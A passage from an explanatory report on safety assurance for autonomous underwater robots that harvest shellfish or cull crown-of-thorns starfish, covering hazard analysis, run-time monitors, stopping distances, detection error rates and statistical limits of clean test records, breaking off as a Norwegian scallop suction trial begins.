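| The gripper kills a neighbouring animal in fewer than 1 pick in 1,000 | Picks in a tank at realistic spacing, then video from the seabed |
| The thrusters raise too little mud to break the sediment limit | A computer model of the mud cloud, checked against sediment traps on the same kind of seabed |
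| The robot stops work outside its operating limits | Proofs about the stopping software, and tests of the real robot with faulty sensors |
| Bycatch and sediment stay below both limits in actual use | Bycatch counts and sediment measurements from a limited sea trial |

Some of these short claims need a lot of evidence. Even if the gripper never killed a neighbour, the operator would need about 3,000 picks to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, which would take 88 hours at the contest pace. A demonstration with a few dozen clean picks would be very weak evidence for the claim.

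The claim about protecting the animals is the one engineers are least able to support. The template by Dong and colleagues has an equivalent step, which calls for a separate argument for why meeting the requirements makes the system safe enough. In a factory, that argument may rest on an established safety standard, but for a shellfish lease it has to come from biologists. Every other branch of the case could succeed while this one failed, for example if half a millimetre of mud killed the animals.

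The top claim also leaves out noise, light, disease and most other ways the robot could harm the environment. That is acceptable if the operator says the case covers only bycatch and sediment, but it would be misleading to present it as showing that the robot is harmless.

The other branches are needed even though the sea trial measures the outcomes directly, because a regulator needs some reason to allow the trial. If too many animals died in the trial, the operator could also use these branches to check which claim had failed, instead of guessing whether the camera or the gripper was to blame.

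### Which hazards the underwater cases cover

The published cases for underwater robots apply these methods carefully, but mainly to protect people, structures and the robots themselves. Dong and colleagues simulated a BlueROV2, a small commercial robot, inspecting objects such as a pipe and an oil barrel in a virtual wave tank. They analysed requirements that the robot recognise every object due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from the objects and dock safely. They used a HAZOP to trace how a wrong label from the recognition software could lead to erratic steering and then a collision, and a fault tree to show how that failure combined with others. They developed the detailed argument only for labelling objects, and left position-finding, detection timing and object tracking for later work. They observe that regulators may care more about environmental effects, but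 none of the four requirements directly addresses these effects.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents an assurance case for an AUV designed for light underwater maintenance. In the example, the AUV works in an enclosed pond, and the two main hazards are hitting something and making a splash that endangers workers and equipment beside the pond. Part of the evidence concerns the power supply of the obstacle sensor. Its safety-related parts have a combined rate of 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 would defeat the safety goal without any safeguard catching them. About 93 per cent of failures are therefore harmless or covered by a safeguard, against a target of 90 per cent.

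*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Environment Agency. The underwater example was a pair of robots that inspect the poles of a pier and pinch them at different heights to test their strength. Participants wanted a systematic hazard analysis, explicit assumptions, tests in simulation and the real world, and evidence that human operators can intervene. Developers could not meet the last demand in the usual way for an AUV that is out of acoustic range.

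The participants also said that the underwater case should cover harm the robot might cause inadvertently, but the report does not examine any ecological hazard in detail. An obvious one is the removal of marine growth. Divers now clear it away before they inspect piers, and a robot that takes over the job may have to do the same. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the comments anonymous, so readers cannot tell what the Environment Agency asked for.

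More recent work has a similar emphasis. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 cases, including a BlueROV that follows pipes and cables for a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The BlueROV's main hazards are collisions, losing track of its surroundings, and failures in managing its battery and faults. Damage to wildlife or habitat is not among the main hazards in any of the 11 cases. Avoiding collisions can still help marine life, since a robot that hits a pipeline might cause a leak and one that hits a reef might break it, but a robot can also bury a reef in mud without coming close enough to count as a collision.

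### Environmental harm as an "ethical hazard"

Hazard analysis can cover such damage by including "ethical hazards", a term from BS 8611, the British Standards Institution (BSI) guide to the ethical design of robots. An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm, which covers anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper from the RAIN research programme on robots for the nuclear industry, recommends that every hazard assessment include ethical hazards. It advises developers to find them early, because they are much harder to remove from a finished robot.

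It is less clear whether the current standard covers environmental hazards. BSI withdrew the edition that the white paper cites, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), in March 2023 and replaced it with a revised one. In its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI counted environmental hazards as ethical hazards, along with psychological and social ones. But its summary of the published edition (BSI, 2023) mentions only psychological and social hazards. This may just be loose wording, but an operator should not assume that BS 8611 covers harm to marine life.

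The label is useful when it gets a biologist into the design meeting. But the 2016 edition puts environmental issues in the same guide as deception by robots and addiction to them, which are hard to express as failure rates. The whole group could therefore end up in a separate document that nobody connects to the fault trees. Crushing a sponge is a physical event with causes and a frequency, so it belongs in the same analysis as a collision, with its own limit.

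### The Last Response Engine

Careful design of the main software cannot remove every hazard, especially when that software learned its task from examples. The RAIN white paper recommends placing a simpler "governor" between such software and the rest of the robot. The governor is a run-time monitor that stops or overrides the robot when the robot nears a forbidden state. It should be simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, and the white paper suggests that it may need separate hardware so that one fault cannot disable both the main software and the monitor.

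The AUV that Wei and colleagues describe has a monitor named the Last Response Engine. Commands from a human operator or from the navigation software go to the engine, and the autopilot, which drives the thrusters, acts only on what the engine passes on. The engine keeps a register of the obstacles that the sensors have found and works in four modes:

| Mode | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| Operator control | Passes the operator's commands to the autopilot |
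| Main operating | Controls normal autonomous travel, at up to full speed |
| High caution | Slows the robot to 0.1 metres a second near an obstacle |
| Collision avoidance | Steers away when a collision would otherwise be likely |

Fixed rules determine when the robot can change modes. For example, it can switch from operator control to autonomous travel only if it is moving at no more than 0.1 metres a second, the nearest moving obstacle is more than 7.5 metres away and the nearest fixed one is more than 0.3 metres away. It must also be outside all exclusion zones, where autonomous operation is not allowed. In the pond, these zones lie along the wall and just below the surface. At sea, an operator could draw similar zones around eelgrass or a reef, so the engine could help protect these habitats with little change to its logic.

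Because the rules are few and exact, engineers can examine them by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the software has a stated property. One way is model checking, in which a program goes through every state the model can reach. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) checked a 643,972-state model of a mail delivery robot in about 40 seconds for each combination of settings. Model checking did not suit the Last Response Engine because its model includes real numbers, such as speeds and distances, that can take infinitely many values. A logical proof can cover all these values at once, so for the engine they used Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks such proofs.

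They proved that the model of the engine is free from deadlock, meaning that it can never reach a state from which no further step is possible. This matters because a monitor that freezes cannot slow the robot down. However, a monitor can be free from deadlock and still give unsafe orders, such as full speed towards an obstacle.

The proof therefore does not imply that the robot avoids collisions. Avoiding them also requires the sensors to detect the obstacle, the engine to respond early enough, and the thrusters to slow the robot as expected. Wei and colleagues used an automatic search of the diagram to check that the model contains the right rules for entering high caution mode, but they left open the argument that the software matches the model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on valid requirements and models, and that the models in their examples were small.

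Checks during a mission can test some of these assumptions. Wei and colleagues built a tool that examines the obstacle readings every 50 milliseconds and marks part of the assurance case as invalid if a value is implausible, such as an obstacle deeper than 10 metres. This would catch many broken sensors, and the robot could respond by stopping, but it would miss a believable error, such as a sensor that puts the pond wall 8 metres away when it is 3. They have tried the tool on the AUV only with simulated data.

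### How early a monitor must act

The link between a monitor's rules and the robot's physical behaviour is easiest to see in a calculation of stopping distance. Suppose a robot is descending at 1 metre a second. The sensors, monitor and thrusters take half a second to respond, after which the thrusters reduce its speed by 0.25 metres a second every second. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking, the robot needs

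d = vt + v²/2a = (1 × 0.5) + 1²/(2 × 0.25) = 2.5 metres

The monitor must act while the robot is more than 2.5 metres above the seabed. If it acted only at 2 metres, the robot would hit the bottom at 0.5 metres per second.

The real threshold has to be higher. If the height sensor can read 20 centimetres too high and the local sponges stand 30 centimetres tall, the threshold has to be 3 metres. Checking the height only every 50 milliseconds could add another 5 centimetres.

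A picking robot has to work below this height, so a fixed minimum would be useless. A better rule lowers the maximum speed as the robot descends. Without the extra margins, the same formula gives maximum speeds of 0.59 metres a second at a height of 1 metre, 0.39 at half a metre and 0.13 at 10 centimetres. At the 0.1 metres a second that the Last Response Engine sets near obstacles, this robot would stop within 7 centimetres.

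Engineers could prove that a robot obeying the rule can stop in time for every combination of height and speed. No number of test dives could cover them all. But the proof would depend on the delay and braking values in the formula. A robot carrying a full load of scallops might slow by only 0.2 metres per second each second, which would raise its stopping distance from full speed to 3 metres. Engineers can therefore use the worst load in the proof and then measure the braking of a fully loaded robot in a tank.

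Braking can also cause damage. To slow a descent, the vertical thrusters push water down towards the seabed, so a robot that stops hard just above a sponge could avoid hitting it but still cover it in mud. Under a hazard analysis limited to collisions, that stop would be a success. Including sediment in the analysis would probably lead to a slower descent and gentler braking higher up.

### The limits of proof

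Engineers can represent height, speed and area exactly in a model of a robot, so they can prove statements about these quantities within that model. To prove that a sponge is unharmed, they would need a complete and accurate model of how sponges respond to pressure, sediment and disturbance, which biologists do not have. The robot also has no sensor for a sponge's health, and a sponge that looks intact at first may die weeks later under a thin layer of mud.

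Engineers can replace the biological statement with a physical one, for example that the robot stays at least 2 metres from every sponge on its map. As with the five-metre rule for eelgrass, biologists still have to check the map and the distance. The proof also depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, the robot could drive over a sponge even when engineers have proved that its estimated position never enters the protected zone, so the operator would have to widen the zone.

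The RAIN white paper uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between what designers assume about the environment and what the robot meets there. Farrell and colleagues compare 11 cases, including a robotic arm for collecting space debris. A test of the arm revealed such a gap when requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. For the pipe-following BlueROV, Farrell and colleagues list environmental uncertainty and the robot's partial view of its surroundings as unsolved problems.

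Design evidence is still useful. The white paper cites an analysis of 33 software faults that occurred in field tests of one robot, which found that even a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of them. Developers can therefore use simulation to remove many faults cheaply before a robot goes near a reef. Simulation is much less useful for discovering that the mud on a particular lease is finer than the designers expected, because it relies on their assumptions about the mud.

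The white paper recommends combining proofs, simulations and physical tests, and using the results of each to correct the others. For the scallop robot, engineers could prove that the speed rule works for an assumed braking distance, use a simulation to search for currents in which the rule fails, and then measure the real braking distance in a tank. If the robot took 3 metres to stop instead of the assumed 2.5, they would change the model and run the proof again.

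### Confirmation bias in assurance cases

The usual criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them want the top claim to be true, so they tend to collect evidence for it and stop when the diagram looks complete. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on finding weaknesses in such cases, gives the example of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that those who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

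A maker of marine robots could easily make the same mistake. It might take several seasons without a complaint as evidence that its machine is gentle, when nobody was looking at the seabed. Numbers give only limited protection. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. An operator who disliked the result of the scallop robot's fault tree could assume that the second check misses 1 mistake in 100 instead of 1 in 10, and the calculation would still look precise.

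Independent review is the traditional remedy, and Wei and colleagues note that assurance cases often go through it before certification. Reviewers have no stake in the design, but their time is limited. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, three engineers each built a case for the same power supply, and each case for that one part had between 98 and 110 elements. A reviewer of a whole robot would face far more, and a software specialist may not notice that an argument about sediment assumes the wrong type of mud.

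Another remedy is to write the doubts into the case. Engineers call a specific reason why a claim, argument or piece of evidence might be wrong a "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out three categories of defeater, which also apply to a scallop robot. A doubt about the logic might be that low bycatch and little sediment do not show that the seabed is healthy. A doubt about the evidence might be that all the test images came from calm, clear days. A doubt about the context might be that a storm has moved the sandbanks since the survey.

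*Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how serious it could be. This record matters most when someone dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check their reasoning. A reviewer can verify a statement such as "We surveyed the lease again in March and the sandbanks had moved less than a metre", but can check little in "We considered the storm and judged it unimportant".

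The search for doubts can also suffer from the same bias. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a search without a systematic method can become superficial, and its results depend on the reviewers' expertise. The people writing a case may list and answer a dozen minor doubts but leave out the one that could stop the project. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a stronger approach, in which people also develop counterclaims and whole counter-cases. For a harvesting robot, the regulator could require the operator to pay a marine biologist, whom the operator did not choose, to build the strongest case that the robot will break its limits. The operator would then have to answer that case with evidence before the first dive.

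## Evidence from recognition tests: can the robot tell what it must not touch?

The assurance case for the scallop robot requires that the software mistake another animal for a scallop in fewer than 1 in 50 picks. Engineers check such a figure by running the software on labelled pictures and counting its mistakes. But the labels are sometimes wrong, and the pictures often differ from what the robot will encounter at work.

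### Training and scoring

Most recognition software learns from examples. People draw a box around each animal in thousands of images and name it. A training program then adjusts the software until its boxes and names match theirs as closely as possible. Developers test the software on labelled images that they kept out of the training. Software can learn in the same way from sonar images, which are made from echoes. Sonar works in water too murky for a camera, but echoes carry no colour and little fine detail, so sonar is probably better for finding a mound of oysters than for telling which ones are alive.

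The software gives each detection a score between 0 and 1, and the robot acts only if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a detection of something that isn't there, such as a "scallop" that is really a crab. A false negative is an animal the software misses. Two fractions summarise these errors:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all the animals that were there

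The limit of 1 wrong pick in 50 requires a precision above 98 per cent. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Developers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, an average that is low if either is low.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is easier to grasp but can hide large differences. In *AI-driven Dispensing of Coral Reseeding Devices for Broad-scale Restoration*, Raine, Olivastri and colleagues (2025) tested software that decides where a boat should drop ceramic holders containing young corals. Two versions agreed with marine scientists on 77 and 78 per cent of images, but one found only 38 per cent of the places the scientists would have chosen, while the other found 67 per cent. Even with the better version, about 40 per cent of the drops would have been in places the scientists rejected.

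Precision also depends on how common the target is, so the precision of a robot that kills starfish would fall as it reduced their numbers. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of starfish and wrongly reports 1 per cent of other objects as starfish. Among 1,000 objects that include 100 starfish, it reports 90 starfish and 9 other things, a precision of 91 per cent. If only 10 of the objects are starfish, it reports 9 of them and about 10 other things, so just over half of its detections are wrong.

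### Which error does the damage

| Job | Result of a false positive | Result of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Picking scallops | The robot takes another animal | The robot leaves a scallop behind |
| Injecting starfish | The robot injects another animal | The starfish goes on eating coral |
| Avoiding sponges or eelgrass | The robot makes a needless detour | The robot damages them |
| Mapping oysters for a dredge | The dredge works ground with few live oysters | The farmer misses part of the crop, or the dredge crosses a reef it should have avoided |
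| Finding invasive species on a hull | Divers make a needless inspection | The species reaches another port |
| Finding spilled oil | Crews go to clean water | Responders leave a marsh unprotected |

A picking robot has to recognise both what it may take and what it must avoid, and a mistake in either can do ecological harm. It needs a high confidence threshold for identifying a scallop and a low one for flagging a possible sponge. The operator should report precision for scallops and recall for sponges, because a single F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight. *Harmonizing the Deep* (2026) reports that users of its software for monitoring invasive species in Arctic and Atlantic waters cared more about avoiding missed detections than about overall accuracy.

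### Recognising live oysters

A dredge that follows an oyster map from Maryland's S3AM system can be no more selective than the map. A living oyster can look much like an empty shell.

In *ODYSSEE*, Lin, Mange and colleagues (2024) trained software to find oysters in images from an underwater robot. They had 2,025 labelled photographs, including some from Chesapeake Bay and Delaware Bay. To get more images, they scanned ten oysters in 3D, scattered copies over a virtual seabed and used an image generator to turn the results into 4,000 realistic pictures. They trained the software on these and 30 per cent of the real photographs, then tested it on the rest. The best version scored 0.657 out of 1 on a standard measure that averages precision over different levels of recall.

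That score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. Campbell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI currently capable of identifying wild oysters?*, gave the software, five oyster biologists and five people with little experience the same 150 images of a Delaware reef. The software finished in 40 seconds. On average, the biologists took over two hours and the less experienced people took four and a half hours. They then compared the answers for each oyster in 30 of the images. They counted an oyster as live if at least three annotators had marked it live, which gave 91 live oysters.

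| | Oysters marked live | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODYSSEE | 98 | 44% | 47% | 63% |
| Biologists, on average | 72 | 61% | 48% | 73% |
| Non-experts, on average | 49 | 74% | 40% | 76% |

The paper has swapped its precision and recall figures, because people who marked 49 oysters on average could not have found 74 per cent of 91. Once corrected, the figures show that the software found about as many live oysters as the biologists did but raised far more false alarms. In a stricter comparison that separated dead and doubtful oysters, only 36 of the software's 98 detections were live oysters; 26 were dead, 33 were oysters whose state the annotators could not determine, and 3 were not oysters.

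The people's answers are also an unreliable measure of the truth. Their agreement averaged only 41 per cent for the 91 live oysters. Mud holds some dead oysters shut, and Campbell and colleagues note that any method based on images would probably count these as live. Someone handling them could notice their odd weight and sound.

The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the team filmed when the water was fairly clear and excluded unreadable images. The software did worse on the clearest images, although people did better on them. An operator therefore cannot assume that software tested in cloudy water will be safer in clear water.

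Campbell and colleagues think the software is already good enough to plan harvest routes from the relative abundance of oysters. That is plausible for finding the dense part of a farmed bed, but the same estimates are a poor basis for deciding what to spare. Software that mistakes dead shell for live oysters could send a dredge across an old reef that has little to harvest but shelters other animals.

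Counting the oysters by hand would make a better test. In December 2024, divers counted oysters on the bottom at Oxford, Maryland, to check and calibrate the counts from the University of Maryland's robot, according to NOAA's *NCCOS Supports Smart Technologies for Oyster Farming (Video)*. NOAA gives no error rates. An independent test would also need new counts, since software calibrated to one set of counts should match that set well.

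### The crown-of-thorns robots

A robot that injects animals does harm as soon as it injects the wrong one, whereas a mistake on an oyster map can be corrected before a dredge follows it. Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and outbreaks have destroyed large areas of it on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Divers kill the starfish with a single injection of household vinegar or ox bile, according to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown of thorns starfish control program*. Roboticists at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built COTSbot, an AUV, to do the same. It could search for up to eight hours and give more than 200 injections, according to QUT (2015).

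The recognition problem took years to solve. An early version relied on the starfish's spiky texture and stalled at about 65 per cent accuracy, partly because some corals are spiky too (ASME, *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*). *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes a laboratory test of a later version, in which a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of the starfish on a reef.

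In the first reef trials, people had to approve each injection. COTSbot was tethered to a boat with a wireless link, so the team could check every starfish it identified through its cameras. Once satisfied, they let it work alone while they watched. Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016) reports this and the team's goal of having no false positives, but not how many proposed injections the team rejected. That number would have been the most useful result of the trials. If the team had rejected 5 out of 200, for instance, the software's precision would have been 97.5 per cent, and a regulator could have judged whether that was acceptable without a person checking.

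QUT has publicised an accuracy of 99.4 per cent for RangerBot, COTSbot's successor, in *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* and elsewhere, without describing the test. The figure does not show how often the robot would inject the wrong thing. Among 1,000 objects that include 10 starfish, software that never reported a starfish would be 99 per cent accurate. Software with 99.4 per cent accuracy would make 6 mistakes. If all 6 were other objects mistaken for starfish, the robot would inject 16 objects, 6 of them wrongly. QUT also says the bile salts it injects have "no residual effects on the environment", but that claim concerns injections into the right animal.

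Human approval is harder without a cable, because a full photograph takes a long time to send by sound. But a ten-kilobyte thumbnail takes eight seconds at ten kilobits a second. A robot within acoustic range could wait for approval before each injection, if the thumbnail shows enough detail to tell a starfish from a spiky coral. Out of range, it could photograph the animal and leave it alone, as COTSbot's designers had it do when its identification was uncertain.

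Divers still carry out the reef's control programme, with six vessels and more than 100 crew, according to the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *detecting crown of thorns starfish outbreaks*. Recent work uses recognition software only to find the starfish. *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera sled that a boat tows over the reef while software examines the images and a person confirms each detection on a tablet. In the final test, the software found about 92 per cent of the starfish, and 93 per cent of its detections were correct. That precision is good for a survey, since a person takes only a few seconds to reject a false alarm. A robot with the same precision and no human check would inject the wrong target about 14 times in 200.

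The software's precision is probably lower on the reef than in the test, because starfish are much rarer there. About 61 per cent of the test images contained a starfish. On a trip off Mackay in February 2025, the sled took 155,722 images and found 19 confirmed starfish (Lawrence, Gladish and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing the Crown-of-thorns starfish and coral monitoring design plan*). If the software had raised one false alarm in every 1,000 of those images, it would have raised about 156 false alarms, compared with 19 confirmed starfish.

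Recall may be lower at sea as well, because the test counted only starfish that people could see in the images, and many hide under coral. In trials at 18 reefs, the sled found starfish at 8, observers towed behind boats found them at 4, and water samples contained starfish DNA at all 18. The sled covered only part of most reefs, so these figures do not measure its recall, and DNA levels at most reefs suggested very few starfish. But the sled found none at some reefs where the DNA level was high enough to suggest a follow-up survey. A robot could also miss a protected animal that it must avoid if the animal is under a ledge.

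### Why scores fall in new conditions

Recognition software works best on images like those it was trained on. Murky water scatters light and blurs outlines, and red light fades with depth, so the same animal can look different on different days or at different depths. At a new site, the seabed and the species may differ, and familiar species may look different. Rare species appear in few training images or none. Software trained only on scallops, urchins, sea cucumbers and starfish has no category for a seahorse, so it will either miss one or mislabel it. On a robot that stays at sea for months, a film of growth on the lens can slowly blur every image.

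Bainbridge and colleagues' first model, trained on images from another camera, had an F1 score of 64 per cent on images from the sled. After they added thousands of labelled starfish from the sled's images, the score rose to 87 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from having more examples, but the result suggests that a model's score on images from one camera is a poor guide to its performance on images from another.

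Recognition accuracy also depends on location. *ReefNet* (2025), a collection of labelled coral images, notes that software trained for one reef often performs poorly on others, because species, photography and coral naming differ. Developers would miss this problem if they split one site's images at random into a training set and a test set. Testing on a reef left out of training gives a more realistic score. Developers of a shellfish robot would therefore train its software on some leases and test it on one whose images they have never used.

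Labels also get worse in difficult conditions, which makes the fall in recognition performance harder to measure. *Why Domain Matters* (Wille, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared the original labels on 4,260 underwater images with a professional revision. The number of labelled animals rose from 34,433 to 72,982, and the number of labelled scallops almost quadrupled, from 7,406 to 29,052. On average, dark images needed about 2.5 times as many corrections per original label as bright ones, and crowded scenes needed about four times as many as sparse ones.

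If software had correctly found one of the scallops missing from the original labels, the detection would have counted as a false positive, while overlooking the scallop would have carried no penalty. Test scores are therefore among the least trustworthy in crowded beds, where harvesting robots are most likely to work. Wille and colleagues also found that detectors' average scores can hide failures in particular conditions. An operator should report separate scores for murky water, crowded ground and each site.

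### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

No test set can cover everything, so a robot also needs a way to detect conditions that differ from those in its training data. This is called out-of-distribution detection. The easiest approach is to stop the robot when the recognition score is low, but the software can give a high score to something that was not in its training data. For example, a network that can only label four animals may classify a seahorse as a sea cucumber with a very high score.

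Other methods look for signs that the image itself is unusual. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) covers monitors that compare the activity inside the network with activity recorded during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites, among other methods, a second network that learns a compact description of ordinary images, so that an image with an unusual description raises an alarm. Raine and colleagues cite work that combines several classifiers to judge how reliable their answers are on an unfamiliar reef. A cheap turbidity sensor could detect murky water without these methods, and photographing a printed card before each dive would reveal growth on the lens.

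These methods also make errors. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary images, a robot taking four images a second would stop every 25 seconds on average, and its operator would soon be tempted to turn the monitor off. Requiring several flagged images in a row would reduce the false alarms, but by less than if errors were independent, because successive images are nearly identical. Developers therefore need to report how often the monitor stops the robot needlessly and how often it misses unfamiliar conditions. They should measure the misses with species and sites that they did not use to tune the monitor.

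The monitor must also put the robot into a harmless state. For example, a picking robot that meets unfamiliar conditions can open its gripper, rise gently and wait for a person. Settling on the seabed would save power but might crush the animal that triggered the alarm.

### Simulation and test tanks

Developers can be certain of the right answers in simulations and tanks, which is usually not possible with photographs of a reef. A computer that places 500 virtual oysters records where each one is, and a biologist who puts live and dead oysters in a tank knows which are which. Developers can also stage rare events, such as a protected sponge beside a scallop, as often as they like, and make the water cloudier step by step until the software fails. The laboratory arm that Dayoub and colleagues used could repeat the same pass at different speeds and heights, which is difficult on a reef with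 waves.

However, the results depend on how closely the artificial scene resembles the real one. Lin and colleagues trained one version of ODYSSEE with synthetic pictures and another only on real photographs. The synthetic pictures raised the score from 0.639 to 0.645 on the standard measure but lowered it from 0.472 to 0.416 on a stricter one that requires more precise boxes. Campbell and colleagues suggest using more real images, because synthetic ones can leave out features that matter in nature. All the virtual oysters came from ten scanned animals, which are unlikely to represent every shape and state of decay on a wild reef.

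Wille and colleagues criticise tests that imitate new conditions by changing the visual style of existing images. Tinting a photograph green changes the colour of the water but leaves the same animals in the same places. Similarly, tests that use life-size photographs of starfish omit the way live starfish curl up under coral. Developers can rule out software that fails even in these simpler settings, but a pass gives much less assurance.

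### What a clean record proves

Suppose the scallop robot makes 3,000 picks at sea without taking a wrong animal. Its true error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If the robot errs with probability p on each pick, and the picks are independent, the chance of no errors in n picks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that the clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

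p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 3,000 clean picks, the upper bound is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 wrong picks in a million. The last column below applies the bound to fifty robots making 13,600 picks a day.

| Picks without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong picks in a million | Wrong picks by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 136 a day |
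| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1 or 2 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 1 every 10 or 11 weeks |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. The rule applies only when there are no errors. A single error in 3,000 picks raises the upper limit to about 0.16 per cent. The rule also doesn't hold if an operator discards failed trials and repeats the test until one has no errors. A robot with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 picks without an error, but in twenty attempts it has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Regulators can prevent this by requiring operators to register each trial before it starts.

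Repeated images of the same animal are not independent trials. The final starfish test by Bainbridge and colleagues included 1,004 labelled boxes but only 61 starfish, each appearing in about 16 images on average. If the software had missed none, counting each box as a trial would suggest a miss rate below 0.3 per cent, but 61 animals would support only a rate below about 5 per cent. Likewise, 3,000 picks on one lease provide little evidence about other leases.

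The trials also need to give the robot enough chances to make the mistake. Suppose a protected animal is within the robot's reach in 1 pick in 1,000. The 3,000 clean picks would then include about three encounters, and a robot that took the animal 63 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it in all three. To show that the robot takes the animal in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters, the operator would need about 300 encounters without a mistake. At the natural rate, that would take about 300,000 picks, so the only practical option may be to place realistic models of the animal in the robot's path.

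For the same reason, the mix of conditions in the trials has to match the mix the robot will meet in use. If only 300 of the 3,000 picks took place in murky water, the bound for murky water is 1 per cent, ten times the bound for all the picks together. The operator could collect more evidence in murky water or set operating limits that keep the robot out of it.

### Software updates

A clean test record applies only to the version of the software that was tested, because retraining can change the results for many images at once, including images that the old version got right. When Bainbridge and colleagues first retrained their starfish software, its F1 score on single images rose from 64 to 79 per cent, but its score for finding each starfish at least once across a series of images fell from 84 to 83 per cent. With only 61 starfish, that small fall may be due to chance, but the higher score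 on single images still did not show that the software had improved at the task that mattered for counting starfish.

Some robots might change almost continuously. COTSbot's designers planned for it to keep learning from people's verdicts on photographs it could not classify confidently. This would probably improve it over time, but the robot working in December would no longer be the one tested in September. An operator can avoid the problem by collecting new examples during the season and releasing a fixed, tested version at the end.

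Running a new version on all the old test images takes little time and would catch many new faults, but the test becomes less useful with repetition. Bainbridge and colleagues describe adding training images when the software failed on test images, until it performed well enough. This is a sensible way to improve the software, but it gradually fits it to the test, so the final score may be too favourable. Someone outside the development team should hold some of the test images.

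The new version can also run on working robots without controlling them. The old version still chooses the picks, while the robot records every case where the new one would have chosen differently. If the two disagreed on 1 per cent of the fleet's picks, people would have about 136 images a day to check. These checks would reveal many new mistakes before they harmed any animal, but would miss the mistakes that both versions make.

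## Evidence from sea trials of seabed harvesting machines

Recognition tests can show how often a robot would take the wrong animal, but not how its nozzles, grippers and thrusters affect everything around the target animal. Measuring those effects requires a trial on a real seabed, with biologists sampling before and after. Few such trials exist for machines that harvest shellfish. One of the most detailed took place in Norway in 2019, when scientists tested a machine that sucks scallops off the bottom. A crew on a ship operates the machine, but an autonomous robot that harvested by suction would affect the seabed in similar ways. A commercial fishery followed the trial, so readers can also compare the evidence with the claims people later based on it.

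### The collapse of the dredge fishery

The Iceland scallop lives in cold northern waters and takes six to eight years to grow to 60 millimetres, the minimum legal size around Svalbard. Norwegian ships began dredging for it on a large scale in 1985, when cod and capelin were scarce. Sundet and Zimmermann (2020), in *Bestandskartlegging av haneskjell (Clamys islandica) ved Bjørnøya*, write that 26 large vessels had joined the fishery by the end of 1986, and that each typically towed three iron dredges weighing several tonnes. Landings of frozen scallop meat peaked at about 4,000 tonnes in 1987 and soon fell to a few hundred. The last Norwegian catches were in 1992. The ships had fished down every bed and wasted much of their catch, because the dredges crushed many scallops and crews threw away others that were too overgrown for the factories on board.

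Nobody studied what the dredges did to the rest of the seabed. Videos showed large furrows, and big stones lying on some beds that had been flat, so the damage was almost certainly severe, but nobody can say how many animals died.

Sources differ on how far the law restricts dredging for shellfish. *Ava Ocean*, published by Innovation Norway, the state agency that supports Norwegian businesses, states that scraping the seabed for shellfish has been illegal since 1992. *Effekter på bunnfauna av nytt fangstredskap for haneskjell* (Sundet, Jenssen and colleagues, 2019) describes a narrower restriction. Fishers on the coast could still get permits and used small, light dredges, while the authorities refused recent applications to dredge around Svalbard.

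TauTech, now Ava Ocean, applied to fish there with its suction machine, the Harvester. Norway's fisheries directorate replied that TauTech first had to show how the machine affected seabed animals and sediment. TauTech then commissioned a small trial from the Institute of Marine Research, the government's marine science body.

### Four runs in Balsfjord

The trial took place from 21 to 24 January 2019 on a scallop bed about 30 metres deep in Balsfjord, near Tromsø. The Harvester sucks up scallops together with loose shells and other animals. It keeps the large scallops, along with any other large animals, and returns smaller things to the seabed. The crew ran it four times, for 71 minutes in all:

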